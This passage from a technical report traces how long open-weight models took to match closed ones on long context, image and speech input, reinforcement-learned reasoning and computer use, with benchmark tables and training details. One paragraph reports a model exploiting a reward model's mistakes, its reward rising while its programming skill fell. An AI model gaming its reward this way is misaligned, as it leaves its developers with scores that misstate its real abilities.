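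Even the best closed models may not be able to use their full advertised windows. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) asked seven frontier models about novels, including their plots, settings and how much time passes in the story. None kept a stable understanding beyond 64K tokens. That is hard to reconcile with o3's perfect score at twice that length, unless summarising a whole novel is much harder than answering a question about one part of it. LongBench Pro offers some support for this explanation. Every model for which it reports the two types of question separately scored 7 to 11 points lower on questions that required the whole document than on those that required one passage.

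### The lags for long context windows

Anthropic launched Claude's longer window with a demonstration but no test score. Google tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with a needle test, which checks whether a model can find information hidden in a long input. Eleven months later, the larger Qwen2.5-1M model reliably found hidden numbers in texts of up to a million tokens. An earlier open model may have done the same, so the lag is at most 11 months.

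YaRN provides its code and uses a public collection of books for fine-tuning, so others can extend Llama 2's context window the same way, but they can't repeat Meta's original training of the model. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen2.5-1M and the software to run it, but not its training data.

| Technique | Working equivalent | Trained open weights | Matched launch score | Held-out match | Full recipe |
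|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window of about 100,000 tokens | −6 days (StoryWriter, 65,000 tokens), or 113–142 for at least 100,000 (YaRN) | The same | No launch score | Not measured for Claude; about 8 months behind GPT-4o (DeepSeek-R1) | 113–142 days (YaRN, stretching only) |
| Window of a million tokens | Within 28 days either way (LWM) | The same | At most about 11 months on simple retrieval (Qwen2.5-14B-1M); about 6 months on RULER at 128K (Jamba 1.5 Large) | Not measured | Undated |

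## Image and other multimodal input

OpenAI announced image input for GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 but did not start offering it to ChatGPT's paying users until September. In April, academic groups released LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, open models that could discuss a picture, about a month after OpenAI's announcement and about five months before the release.

### How an image reaches a language model

Before a language model processes a text, it looks up an embedding, a list of several thousand numbers, for each token. To add an image, developers convert it into lists of the same length and place them among the token embeddings.

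Converting an image into input for a language model usually takes two components. The first, an image encoder, is a separate neural network that divides the picture into small squares and computes a list of numbers for each one. The second, a connecting layer, converts those lists into a form the language model can use. For the encoder, many early open models used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on captioned images and released for anyone to use.

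Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, gave LLaVA a very simple connecting layer. For a picture X,

Z = g(X) and H = W × Z

where g is the encoder, Z is its output, W is a grid of numbers that training adjusts, and H is the set of lists that the language model receives. CLIP splits the picture into 256 squares and produces 1,024 numbers for each. W converts these into 5,120 numbers, the length of an embedding in the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, which served as LLaVA's language model. The whole connecting layer therefore has about 5.2 million weights (1,024 × 5,120), or 0.04% as many as Vicuna.

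DeepMind's earlier Flamingo instead added attention layers inside the language model that let it use the image while processing the text. BLIP-2, an open model from January 2023, put a small network called a Q-Former between the image encoder and the language model to condense the encoder's output.

### Training LLaVA

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they trained only the connecting layer, using 595,000 captioned pictures. The model received a picture and a request to describe it briefly, and learned to predict the real caption. In the second, they trained the connecting layer and Vicuna together on 158,000 examples of conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning about pictures.

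Few examples of questions and answers about images existed, and OpenAI did not yet offer a model that could take images as input and write more. Liu and colleagues instead distilled from the text-only GPT-4. For pictures in a public collection, they gave it human-written captions and the coordinates of the objects, but not the pictures themselves. For a photo of people loading luggage into a car, GPT-4 wrote a question about the challenges these people faced and an answer about fitting everything in. The researchers then trained LLaVA on the question and answer together with the photo.

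Training took about 14 hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips, or 112 chip-hours, which would cost about $220 to $340 at an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour. That estimate excludes the cost of making CLIP and Vicuna and of generating the examples with GPT-4, but the low training cost explains how a university group could build a copy within weeks.

Researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia built MiniGPT-4 to test a guess about GPT-4, whose design OpenAI had not disclosed. According to *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024), they suspected that GPT-4's skill with pictures came mostly from its advanced language model. They connected Vicuna to BLIP-2's encoder and Q-Former, again with a single layer, which they trained first on a large collection of captioned pictures and then on a smaller, better one (*MiniGPT-4*, 2023).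 On a test of describing photos, MiniGPT-4 succeeded more than 65% of the time and BLIP-2 less than 30%, which fits their guess but does not show how GPT-4 works.

### How good the first versions were

LLaVA's developers reported a score of 85.1% relative to GPT-4. The comparison was again with the text-only version of GPT-4, which answered from captions and object positions, so the score did not measure LLaVA against GPT-4's image input. Text-only GPT-4 also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 10. The developers generated the test's 90 questions about 30 pictures by the same method as LLaVA's training examples.

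On a second test, with 60 questions about 24 more varied pictures, LLaVA's relative score fell to 67.3%. BLIP-2 scored 38.1%, and an early version of OpenFlamingo, an open copy of Flamingo, scored 19.1%. LLaVA was clearly better at following instructions, though its own developers made the test.

"Visual Instruction Tuning", the paper that introduced LLaVA, makes a more direct comparison using a picture from OpenAI's GPT-4 paper and the question of what is unusual about it. GPT-4's published answer was that a man was ironing on a board attached to the roof of a moving taxi. LLaVA also recognised the ironing and called it unsafe, but when asked what was happening, it added that the man was holding a portable ladder. BLIP-2 described a man sitting on the back of a yellow cab. In a different test, LLaVA reported strawberry-flavoured yogurt in a fridge that held strawberries and yogurt, but none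 of that flavour. LLaVA could answer the same kind of question about an image as GPT-4, but a few examples from OpenAI's own paper cannot show how close it came.

### Three possible start dates

The earliest reasonable start date is April 2022, when DeepMind published *Flamingo*. Flamingo could attempt a new image task after seeing a few examples, and Liu and colleagues compare its importance to GPT-3's. DeepMind did not release the weights.

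The table gives lags in days from each start date. Where only the month of a date is given, the lag is a range that allows for any day in that month.

| Open version | Date | After Flamingo's paper (April 2022) | After GPT-4's announcement (14 March 2023) | After general access (September 2023) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BLIP-2 | January 2023 | 246–305 | −72 to −42 | −272 to −213 |
| OpenFlamingo, first version | March 2023 | 305–364 | −13 to 17 | −213 to −154 |
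| LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 | April 2023 | 336–394 | 18 to 47 | −182 to −124 |
| OpenFlamingo, full report | August 2023 | 458–517 | 140 to 170 | −60 to −1 |
| Molmo | September 2024 | 855–913 | 537 to 566 | 337 to 395 |

LLaVA's lag is thus about a year, about a month or about minus five months, depending on which dates are compared. The negative figure is measured from release to release, so it is the right one for comparing when people could use each model. It does not mean open developers had the idea first, because MiniGPT-4 was a response to what OpenAI had already shown.

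Flamingo's paper also gave followers a design, GPT-4's announcement gave them examples of what was possible, and general access gave them a teacher, a model that could generate training data. As late as September 2023, *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) noted that no strong teacher for images was publicly available. By November, *To See is to Believe* (2023) had used GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 with image input, to write 220,000 training examples. These examples were meant to replace LLaVA's originals, some of which were wrong because the text-only GPT-4 had worked from incomplete descriptions of the images.

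It seems fairer to treat BLIP-2 as a precursor than as the first open version, even though it can answer questions about pictures. GPT-4 introduced a chatbot that could follow all kinds of instructions about a picture, while BLIP-2 often just described what the picture showed. LLaVA does not fully count as open because, like StableVicuna, it builds on LLaMA's restricted weights.

Scaffolds make the date of the first working equivalent less certain. Liu and colleagues list several systems in which a language model passes parts of a task to separate vision programs, including Visual ChatGPT and VisProg. VisProg's paper came out in November 2022, about four months before GPT-4 was announced. If one of these systems was available before the announcement and fully met the definition, the lag from the announcement would be negative too.

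### Reproducing Flamingo

In *OpenFlamingo*, Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023) described an explicit attempt to reproduce DeepMind's Flamingo. They released the code and models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Like Flamingo, the models use extra attention layers to connect an image encoder to a language model. *Leveraging OpenFlamingo for Multimodal Embedding Analysis of C2C Car Parts Data* (2025) explains that the encoder and language model keep their original weights, so training changes only the connecting parts. The training data came from public collections of web pages and captioned images.

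On seven sets of image tasks, the OpenFlamingo models averaged 80% to 89% of the performance of the corresponding Flamingo models, which would not have met Cottier's 2% limit for a replication. With a simple connecting layer and examples generated by GPT-4, LLaVA was already a more useful chatbot than the first OpenFlamingo. Developers who wanted a product therefore had little reason to stay close to DeepMind's Flamingo.

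### Molmo and the full recipe

LLaVA's developers released their data, weights and code in April 2023, so others could repeat the image training from the start. But GPT-4 had generated the examples for the second training stage, and making more the same way required OpenAI's model.

Deitke, Clark and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington removed this dependence in *Molmo and PixMo* (2024). They built the Molmo models and PixMo, a collection of training data. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), PixMo contains detailed captions, questions with free-form answers and examples of pointing to things in a picture, all collected without closed vision models.

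The largest version of Molmo uses Alibaba's Qwen2-72B as its language model and OpenAI's CLIP as its encoder, and neither company has released the data behind them, so the same survey's description of Molmo as "built entirely from scratch" is too strong. Molmo provides a full recipe for adding vision to a language model, but not for building the whole system. September 2024 is the earliest possible date for it, since the institute released the data and training code after the first weights.

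### Matching GPT-4V's scores

Models could answer part of some early image tests from the text alone. LLaVA scored 90.9% on ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions, and the text-only GPT-4 scored 82.7%. Even on the questions that came with a picture, GPT-4 got 70.8% right without seeing it. Liu and colleagues observed that some of these questions did not need the picture.

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) introduced a harder test in November 2023. It has 11,500 university-level questions in 30 subjects, from art to engineering. The pictures include medical scans, chemical structures and sheet music. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), the questions come from exams, textbooks and professional material, and their authors chose or wrote them so that the answer depends on the picture. Most questions are multiple choice. For the rest, a program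 converts numbers and short answers to a standard form before checking them.

GPT-4V scored about 56% on MMMU, but this is a substitute for a launch score because MMMU did not exist when OpenAI released image input. By October 2025, a small open model scored about the same. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) reports scores for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B of 58.0% on MMMU's development questions and 54.2% on its validation questions. The evaluation limited answers to 512 tokens, which may have lowered both scores.

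Larger open models had probably reached GPT-4V's level about a year earlier. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* reports that the largest Molmo matched GPT-4o, OpenAI's newer model, across 11 academic benchmarks and about 325,000 human comparisons. Molmo appeared in September 2024, about four months after GPT-4o and a year after GPT-4V became generally available. But Molmo's developers ran the comparison, and a model can do well across 11 tests overall and still do poorly on MMMU, so a year is only a rough estimate of how long open models took to match GPT-4V's score.

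### Finding mistakes in furniture

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a test that developers could hardly have prepared for. Its staff built three pieces of IKEA furniture with deliberate mistakes and took 60 photos. A model has to compare each photo with the assembly instructions and find the mistake.

The idea came out of a staff meeting. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* describes an earlier version, in which the staff labelled the pieces and asked models to find the step where each was first used. They also tried following a model's building instructions almost literally. Researcher Greg Burnham said the results were often chaotic, according to Ethnos' *AI vs IKEA* (2026).

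The best score on a test of IKEA furniture assembly rose from 28% to 80% in 10 months, and open-weight models were about 7 months behind closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The 28% score dates from November 2025 and the 80% score is GPT-6 Astra's, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026). DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, a machine-written news item, names Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the open model 7 months behind.

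With only 60 photos, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about ten points. The best score rose by about five points a month on average, so a ten-point error could change the measured lag by about two months. The photos also come from only three builds, so a model that misunderstands one set of instructions may get many photos wrong.

Still, seven months is longer than the four-month average that Epoch AI found across many kinds of tests earlier in 2026. One possible reason is that some open developers have added image input late. Moonshot's K2 models, first released in July 2025, accepted only text until K2.5 in January 2026 (Willison 2026, *Kimi K2.5*). Moonshot added vision by continuing pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. LLaVA's method produced a first copy with fewer than a million examples, but Moonshot used far more data to compete at the frontier.

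A second test of spatial reasoning suggests a shorter lag. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw floor plans of 50 apartments from about 20 photos of each. Kimi K3 ranks slightly above GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro came out a little over four months before Kimi K3, so the lag on this test may be less than five months. The best closed model, Gemini 4 Carbon, equals the human score of 0.586, on a scale where random plans score 0 and perfect ones score 1.

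### Speech input

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI announced GPT-4o, which can listen and reply aloud without a separate transcription program. The French laboratory Kyutai released the weights of Moshi, an open model that also holds spoken conversations, 128 days later, on 18 September. OpenAI was still bringing GPT-4o's new voice mode to its paying users that month, so the lag is almost zero if counted from general access. Alibaba had released Qwen-Audio, an open model that understands speech but replies in writing, in November 2023, before GPT-4o was announced.

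### The lags for image and speech input

Lags in the image row are counted from GPT-4's announcement unless otherwise noted. Counting from general access in September 2023 shortens each lag by about six months.

| Technique | Working equivalent | Trained open weights | Matched launch score | Held-out match | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image input | At most 18–47 days (LLaVA) | 18–47 days if weights needing approval count (LLaVA), or −72 to −42 on a looser definition (BLIP-2) | About 18 months across 11 tests (Molmo); first match on MMMU undated | Not measured for GPT-4V; about 7 months behind the closed frontier in September 2026 (Kimi K3) | At least 537 days (Molmo, image training only), or 18–47 if examples written by GPT-4 count (LLaVA) |
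| Speech input and output | 128 days (Moshi) | 128 days (Moshi) | Not measured | Not measured | Undated |

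## Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning

Developers train a reasoning model to work through problems at length by rewarding it for correct answers. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model of this kind, on 12 September 2024 and kept most of the method secret. About 11 weeks later, Alibaba released an open-weight model that scored higher than o1-preview on competition mathematics. DeepSeek released R1, with a detailed account of its training, 130 days after o1-preview.

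### How the training works

Suppose a model must find the positive integer n for which n⁴ + 289 is a perfect square. It may try several approaches, make a mistake, notice it and start again. A checking program tests only whether the final answer is 12. For a programming problem, the checker runs the model's code on a set of test cases. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of attempts that ended in correct answers more likely.

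In RLHF, by contrast, a model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek trained a model with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. DeepSeek therefore used fixed rules to score answers to reasoning problems. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check.

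DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using reinforcement learning alone. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens per problem, although the reward rules did not favour length, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. This probably happened because attempts in which the model catches its own errors succeed more often, so training reinforces them.

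Giving an ordinary model more computing time does not have the same effect. When DeepSeek had GPT-4o answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The model started each attempt from scratch, so it could not correct mistakes from earlier ones.

### Group relative policy optimisation

DeepSeek's training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of G answers, and the checker gives each one a reward, r. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for every answer:

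Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose the model's four answers to the problem above are 12, 17, 8 and 145. Only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---:|---:|
| 12 | 1 | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 |
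| 17 | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 145 | 0 | −0.58 |

The algorithm makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. If three of the four had been correct, each correct answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, because the algorithm gives a correct answer more weight when correct answers are rare. If all four are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time.

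For each answer, GRPO tries to maximise

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

where ρ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ within a set range. If ε is 0.2, for example, making a correct answer 50% more likely earns no more credit than making it 20% more likely, which discourages sudden large changes. The term β × D penalises drifting from a reference version of the model, as in RLHF.

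PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, also relies on advantages, but it estimates them with an extra network about as large as the model. This network must predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, which is especially difficult when the model may later reject what it has written. GRPO instead compares each answer with the others in its group, which saves memory and computing. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often generate many more answers per problem with GRPO for this reason. DeepSeek generated 16 per problem for R1.

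GRPO was probably not decisive. In DeepSeek's test on MATH, carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO. DeepSeek had published GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024), seven months before o1-preview. In that paper, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MATH score from 46.8% to 51.7%, with answers of at most 1,024 tokens. R1-Zero's base model was almost 100 times as large, and by the end of training R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens.

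### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published at the launch of o1-preview, attributed the model's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning. It showed that accuracy on the AIME rose steadily with more training and more time to think, but it did not name the algorithm or describe the training problems.

OpenAI also hid o1-preview's full reasoning and showed users only a model-written summary. Its stated reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and a wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable. Competitors could therefore learn that the approach worked and roughly what it involved, but they could not simply train their own models on o1-preview's reasoning.

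### The open versions

| Open version | Date | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---:|
| Tülu 3 | late November 2024 | 69–79 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | late November 2024 | 69–79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 258 |

R1's 130 days consist of 18 in September, 92 from October to December and 20 in January. Dividing by 30.44 gives 4.3 months.

DeepSeek had shown an early version, R1-Lite-Preview, on 20 November 2024 and let people try it on its website. DeepSeek (2024) said that it performed at the level of o1-preview on the AIME and MATH. The preview was not open, though the company promised to release open models later. R1 came out 61 days after the preview.

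Alibaba's Qwen team released the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview the same month, probably between 20 and 30 November, since The Decoder's report on the release mentioned DeepSeek's preview. According to the model's page, Qwen's *QwQ-32B-Preview*, the model may switch languages unexpectedly or reason in circles. The page lists its training only as "Pretraining & Post-training", so the model reproduces what o1-preview does but is not a documented reproduction of how OpenAI trained it.

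Tülu 3, by contrast, reproduced the use of checkable rewards without producing a reasoning model comparable to o1-preview. Lambert and colleagues used these rewards in the final training stage to improve a chat model on mathematics and on following precise instructions. This stage raised the largest version's MATH score from 59.9% to 67.3%, compared with 85.5% for o1-preview.

According to the published accounts, R1 was the first of these to combine both parts. DeepSeek (2025) released it under the MIT licence, which lets people sell products based on the model and train other models on its outputs. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in more stages. It started with thousands of readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 examples and finished with a second round of reinforcement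 learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

DeepSeek estimates that training R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This excludes the cost of pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base, which both models were built on.

### Comparing R1 with o1-preview and o1

OpenAI released the full o1 in ChatGPT in early December 2024, and its system card is dated 5 December (OpenAI, 2024). On 17 December, OpenAI offered developers an updated version. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers. SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing bugs in real software.

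| Test | o1-preview | o1 (17 December) | QwQ-32B-Preview | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | 44.6 | 79.2 | 50.0 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MATH | 85.5 | 96.4 | 90.6 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3 | 75.7 | 54.5 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.3 | 48.9 | – | 43.2 | 49.2 |

DeepSeek reported the scores for the open models, and OpenAI reported those for the closed models. DeepSeek did not test o1 because access from mainland China was difficult. Small differences between scores mean little, since OpenAI's own figures vary. In December, OpenAI (2024) gave o1-preview's AIME score as 42.0% instead of 44.6%.

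QwQ-32B-Preview had already passed o1-preview on the AIME and MATH in November, but was far behind on GPQA's science questions. DeepSeek's R1 beat o1-preview by 35 points on the AIME but still fell slightly short on GPQA. R1-Zero, released with R1, scored higher than o1-preview on all four tests. Part of the difference between R1 and R1-Zero comes from the training that made R1's output easier to read. After the first round of that training, the GPQA score dropped from 75.8% to 66.1%, and later stages recovered only about half of the loss.

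Both the lag and the result depend on which model is treated as the original. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, which it surpassed by a wide margin, but only 46 days after the full o1, which it roughly matched in mathematics and programming. The lag is shorter for the stronger model because it is counted from each original's release, and o1 was released later.

The longer lag is a better measure of how long DeepSeek took to respond to a new technique, because OpenAI had already introduced the technique in September and published early scores for the full o1, including 74.4% on the AIME, so DeepSeek did not start from nothing in December. The 46-day lag is more useful for measuring how long OpenAI's best reasoning model on sale had no open equal on these tests.

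R1 also did well on questions it could not have seen. DeepSeek removed texts from its training data that shared ten-word sequences with the tests, but says that paraphrased questions could have remained. It therefore tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's training. R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%, a difference of less than one problem on the 15-problem exam. R1 scored slightly higher than o1 on the 2024 AMC 12, an easier competition in the same series.

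R1 shared first place with o1 and one of Google's models in blind votes on Chatbot Arena on 24 January 2025, four days after its release. This ranking corrected for style, such as length and formatting, which had helped weaker models in earlier comparisons. DeepSeek chose which results to report, but people outside the company wrote the exams and cast the votes.

### Why SemiAnalysis finds 8.5 months

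Cloutier and colleagues compared whole models for SemiAnalysis by averaging several tests, including the AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very specialised academic questions. They found that R1 was still 12.1 points behind at its release. By their measure, open models closed the initial gap only with R1-0528, DeepSeek's update of 28 May 2025, which came 258 days (8.5 months) after o1-preview. This was about twice the lag for the original R1.

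R1 had matched o1 in mathematics, so its deficit probably came mostly from other subjects. DeepSeek's results suggest factual knowledge was one of them. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, R1 scored 30.1%, and DeepSeek lists o1 at 47.0%. Rewarding correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems can teach a model to check its work, but it is a poor way to teach obscure facts.

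The starting date matters here too. R1-0528 came out 174 days, or 5.7 months, after the full o1. The measured lag ranges from one and a half to eight and a half months, depending on which versions of o1 and R1 are compared.

Cloutier and colleagues also write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but the model had practical weaknesses that the exams did not measure. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, and that worked examples in the prompt made its answers worse.

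### Training a reasoning model or copying one

Once R1 was available, developers could also get a reasoning model by distillation. DeepSeek demonstrated this by fine-tuning six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. It used no reinforcement learning on these models and released them on the same day as R1.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
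| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen with reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | 47.0 | 55.0 |

The last row compares reinforcement learning with copying R1's outputs. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and the model scored 47.0% on the AIME, close to QwQ-32B-Preview. The same base model scored 72.6% when trained on R1's outputs instead, which took far less computing. For a developer with a small model and a small budget, copying was the better choice.

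Even the 7-billion-parameter student beat o1-preview by 11 points on the AIME, although its developer had fine-tuned it only on another model's solutions. It trailed o1-preview by 24 points on GPQA. The 2023 imitations of ChatGPT had a similar weakness, but the R1 students learned to solve maths problems, which is more useful than copying ChatGPT's style.

DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add text from OpenAI's models when it pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base, but it found that some of the web pages it had collected contained answers written by those models. R1 might therefore owe some of its reasoning to them. DeepSeek also ran an experiment that avoids much of this problem. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before any o1 model was available. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned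 version. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve reasoning without any examples from o1, though this small model remained far below R1.

### Small reproductions and full recipes

DeepSeek published R1's weights and explained its method, but did not release the training data or the complete training code. Several projects tried to fill the gap in early 2025. TinyZero applied the R1-Zero method to small models and number puzzles, and Hugging Face's Open-R1 set out to rebuild the missing parts of R1 in public. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO released both data and code for training a reasoning model from an existing base model. The first full recipes therefore appeared roughly four to seven months after o1-preview.

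The projects also changed the algorithm, and others adopted their changes. *AgentMath* (2025) follows DAPO in removing the penalty for drifting from the reference model, to let the model explore more freely. It also adopts DAPO's "Clip-Higher", which raises the upper limit on ρ. With an ordinary limit of 1.2, a word with a probability of 1% gets no further credit once its probability reaches 1.2%. A higher limit lets promising but unlikely steps become common more quickly.

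Newer versions of GRPO also weight long answers differently. DeepSeekMath's version first averages over the tokens in each answer, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts only a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. Newer versions count all tokens equally, as do most reinforcement learning libraries now, according to *PrAg-PO* (2026). A developer training a reasoning model in 2026 can therefore start with standard software, whereas DeepSeek had to build its own.

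### Whether the training teaches new reasoning

It is possible that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at using abilities it already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. The measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If p is the chance of success on a single attempt,

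pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model solves the first 50% of the time and the second 2% of the time, averaging 26% on one attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 95% of the time and the second never, which raises the average to 47.5%. With 200 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost always solves the first and has a 98% chance of solving the second, while the trained model still solves only the first.

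The study found this pattern in several model families, on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had many attempts. The base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. With distillation, however, a student model could learn new ways of reasoning from its teacher.

For most users, the improvement on the first attempt matters most. A base model that finds the answer once in 200 attempts is little help to someone who cannot tell which attempt is right. A correct final number can also come from faulty reasoning or a lucky guess, and more attempts give more chances for both. The finding also may not apply to every form of training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite for reinforcement learning with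 a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems.

If the 2025 study is broadly right, the speed of a reproduction depends heavily on the base model. DeepSeek's experience fits this. Its early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and it saw large gains only after moving to models of 32 billion parameters or more. R1 appeared 25 days after DeepSeek V3, which shares its base model. Until V3's release, outside developers had the algorithm but not the base model that DeepSeek used.

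### The lags for reasoning

The row below counts from o1-preview's release. Counting from the full o1 instead would subtract 84 days from each lag.

| Technique | Working equivalent | Trained open weights | Matched launch score | Held-out match | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | 69–79 days (QwQ-32B-Preview) | 69–79 days (QwQ-32B-Preview), or 130 if the developer must have documented the reinforcement learning (R1) | 69–79 days on the AIME and MATH (QwQ-32B-Preview); 130 on GPQA (R1-Zero) | 130 days (R1, tied with o1 in blind votes) | Roughly 4–7 months (Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, post-training only), or 69–79 days if checkable rewards alone count (Tülu 3) |

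## Computer use

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic gave developers a public beta of computer use, in which a language model controls a computer's mouse and keyboard. OpenAI released its version, Operator, on 23 January 2025. The same month, the Chinese company ByteDance released an open model that beat Anthropic's launch score. Open developers needed another six to eight months to match OpenAI.

### How a model operates a computer

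A scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model outputs an action, such as clicking a specific point or typing some text. The scaffold carries it out, takes a new screenshot and runs the model again, until the model signals that the task is finished or the run reaches a step limit. Anthropic's beta supplied only the model. As Willison explained in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024), developers had to provide the computer themselves.

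Function calling works only with functions that a programmer has described, but computer use can in principle work with any program that has a window. One task in OSWorld, the best-known test of this ability, opens a presentation and asks, "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." A run might go like this, with invented coordinates counted in pixels from the top left of the screen:

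| Step | What the screenshot shows | The model's action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A column of small slides on the left | Click the second-to-last slide at (110, 620) |
| 2 | A border around that slide | Hold Shift and click the last slide at (110, 740) |
| 3 | Borders around both slides | Right-click at (110, 740) |
| 4 | A menu | Click "Duplicate Slide" at (190, 655) |
| 5 | A new blank slide, because the click hit "New Slide" one line higher | Press Ctrl+Z to undo |
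| 6 | The two original slides, still selected | Right-click at (110, 740) |
| 7 | The menu again | Click "Duplicate Slide" at (190, 680) |
| 8 | Copies of both slides | Declare the task finished |

### Hitting the right pixel and recovering from errors

Early models often missed their target, as in step 4. In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them. The models often planned the right steps but missed the button. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* says that training Claude to count pixels accurately was critical because the model struggles to give mouse commands without this skill.

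Strong reasoning does not make up for poor accuracy in locating things on a screen. On a later version of the test, OpenAI's o3 completed 23.0% of tasks alone and 51.0% when paired with Jedi-7B, a small model trained to locate things on a screen, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

The scaffold can also spoil a good click. If it shrinks the screenshot before sending it, it has to convert the model's coordinates back:

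x on the screen = x in the image × (screen width / image width)

Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* warns that the company's API automatically shrinks large images. For the Claude 4.6 models, this happens to any image more than 1,568 pixels long. If the shrunken image is half as wide as the screen, a button that the model finds at 600 pixels is really at 1,200. OSWorld's screen is 1,920 pixels wide, so a scaffold that doesn't account for this may click in the wrong place.

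One missed click can open an advertisement or an unrelated program, and the model then has to detect the error and recover. Xie and colleagues saw models repeat the same bad click until they ran out of steps. The models also receive only separate screenshots, so they can miss a brief notification. Claude accidentally stopped a screen recording and lost the footage while Anthropic was filming its launch demonstrations.

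### Research agents before the beta

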